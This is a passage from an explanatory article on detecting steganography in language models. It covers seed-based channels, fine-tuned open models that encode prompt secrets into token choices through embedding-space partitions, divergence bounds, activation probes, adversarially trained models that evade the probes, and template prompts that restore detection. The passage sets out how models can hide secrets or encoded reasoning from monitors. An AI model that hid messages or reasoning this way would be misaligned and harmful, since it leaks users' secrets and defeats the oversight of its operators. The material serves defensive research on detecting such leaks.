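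An operator who recomputed those texts from the recorded seeds would find nothing wrong. The method carries 32 bits per answer, which is far too slow for stealing a model but enough to send a 128-bit key in four answers. An attacker who can't set the seed might still keep requesting answers until one happens to contain the right signal, so Rinberg and colleagues also require a limit on retries.

Recomputation can't detect a message that the model itself produces. If the model hides a phrase because a prompt asks it to, uses a code it learned in training, or encodes its reasoning, rerunning it produces the same hidden message, so every token matches. To find such messages, a detector has to examine what the model computes.

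### Why fine-tuning defeats divergence tests

An attacker could fine-tune an open model to leak secrets and then publish the model. Even if a bank runs the model on its own servers, any text it publishes from the model could carry a password from the prompt. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) built such models from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.3-70B in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*.

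The code uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. A random plane divides the embeddings into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1. The model learns to encode a four-letter secret in 32 bits by choosing each token from the group that matches the next bit. The two smaller models sent between 17 and 78 percent of secrets without a wrong bit, depending on the training method and the code.

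The bank could compare the suspect model with the original by measuring perplexity or KL divergence. But harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's word choices, which can make a code hard to detect, as it can in reasoning traces. Westphal and colleagues found that both measures rose in their models but stayed within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning.

They also calculated how small the change could be. Suppose the original model gives the most likely token a probability of 0.5 and the second most likely 0.3, and the program always writes the most likely token. If the code requires the second token, the smallest change that makes the two equally likely gives each a probability of about 0.4. The KL divergence is then about 0.04 bits.

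Westphal and colleagues use this figure for a code with 1,024 groups, which would carry ten bits per token. That seems too generous to the attacker, because the best token in the required group would rarely be the model's second choice. If that token's probability were 0.001 and the other tokens were all unlikely, the minimum would be about 1.5 bits. The assumption is more reasonable for their actual models, which hide one bit per token.

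### Reading a secret from the activations

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from these numbers:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are the activations and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. If a high score reliably goes with a 1 and a low score with a 0, the activations contain that bit in an easily readable form.

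Westphal and colleagues put 1,000 random secrets into generic prompts unlike those used in fine-tuning. They recorded activations from four layers of the two smaller models, trained probes on 800 examples and tested them on the other 200. One kind of probe predicted each bit of the code. Another predicted the embeddings of the secret's letters, using the activations from all 32 output tokens.

For most of the codes, the bit probes were 95 to 100 percent accurate at the last layer of the fine-tuned models and about 60 percent accurate on the original models. The paper's headline result, "up to 33%" higher accuracy, is how much better probes read the secret from a fine-tuned model than from the original, not the share of malicious models a defender would catch.

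Bit probes require the defender to know the code, in which case the defender could just decode the text. The embedding probes are more useful because they need only the planted secrets. Their score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and true embeddings, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 when the two are unrelated. The score rose from 0.18 for the original model to 0.51 for one Llama model that had also been trained on ordinary instructions.

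The researchers also ran a test in which they scrambled the bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The embedding probes still recovered the secret better from the fine-tuned models than from the originals, except for the version of Ministral in which fine-tuning changed all the parameters. So the activations can reveal that a model is processing a secret in an unusual way even when the output can't be decoded.

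All these comparisons use the original model as the baseline. They don't show how a probe would score a model with harmless fine-tuning, which might also make parts of the prompt easier for the probe to read. A bank choosing between downloaded models would need those scores to know how many false alarms to expect.

### Holding the wording constant

In *Now You (Still) See Me* (June 2026), Westphal, Douglas and colleagues extended the method to five models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama, Ministral and Phi-4 families. They added a small neural network as a second kind of probe. A probe flags a model only if its score exceeds a threshold at every layer examined, and they set the thresholds for a 5 percent false positive rate on the original models. Each kind of probe flagged four of the five leaking models, and together they flagged all five.

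The researchers then trained models adversarially, and these models evaded both kinds of probe. To detect them again, the researchers kept the same probes but changed the test prompts. The earlier prompts had varied widely in subject and phrasing, while the new ones all followed a single template, such as "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and differed only in topic.

Keeping the prompt's phrasing fixed could make a hidden message easier to detect, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model stores a secret bit unchanged when the prompt is phrased one way and flips it when the prompt is phrased another way. If both phrasings are equally common, the stored bit matches the secret half the time, and a probe given only the stored bit can't predict the secret better than chance. If every prompt has the same phrasing, the stored bit either always matches the secret or always differs from it,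 so the probe can recover the secret.

Westphal and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They divide the activations into a part that reflects the content of the text and a part that reflects only incidental wording. The content part must reveal something about the secret if

entropy of the wording part < entropy of the secret − δ,

where δ is the uncertainty about the secret that remains after reading the output. Their secrets are four printable characters, which allow about 81 million combinations, or 26 bits if all are equally likely. The proof guarantees that the information is present, but not that a simple probe can find it, so the experiment is still necessary.

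The researchers replaced the varied prompts with template prompts in steps, until all 2,000 followed the template. The probes' scores for the adversarially trained models rose above those for the originals, and both kinds of probe again detected all five. The models still leaked 52 to 77 percent of secrets intact, compared with 58 to 79 percent on the earlier prompts.

Going further and using the same prompt for every secret made the test less useful, because probes could then recover a good deal about the secret even from the original models. The defender therefore has to run the original model on the same prompts for comparison. The study also didn't train any models to evade the template test, so it doesn't show whether the test would still work against an attacker who expected it.

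### Using probes on an unknown code

To use the embedding probes, a defender needs the suspect model's parameters, the original model, and one or two thousand prompts containing secrets the defender has planted, but no examples of malicious models or knowledge of the code. Across both studies, the probes worked on several codes without this knowledge, but all of those codes hid a short string taken from the prompt.

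The defender also has to guess what the model leaks and what triggers the leak. In the first study's tests, each secret appeared after a label such as "secret:" or "Key:", as it had in the fine-tuning data. A model that reacted only to account numbers, or only to prompts in another language, might look normal in a test with four-letter secrets.

Encoded reasoning is harder to probe for because the defender doesn't plant the hidden content and may not know what it is. For a maths problem, the probe's labels could be the intermediate results the model is likely to need. But a model that hides nothing also has to compute those results, so finding them in its activations wouldn't show that they are hidden in the written trace. The steganographic gap avoids this problem, but it also requires a task with known answers.
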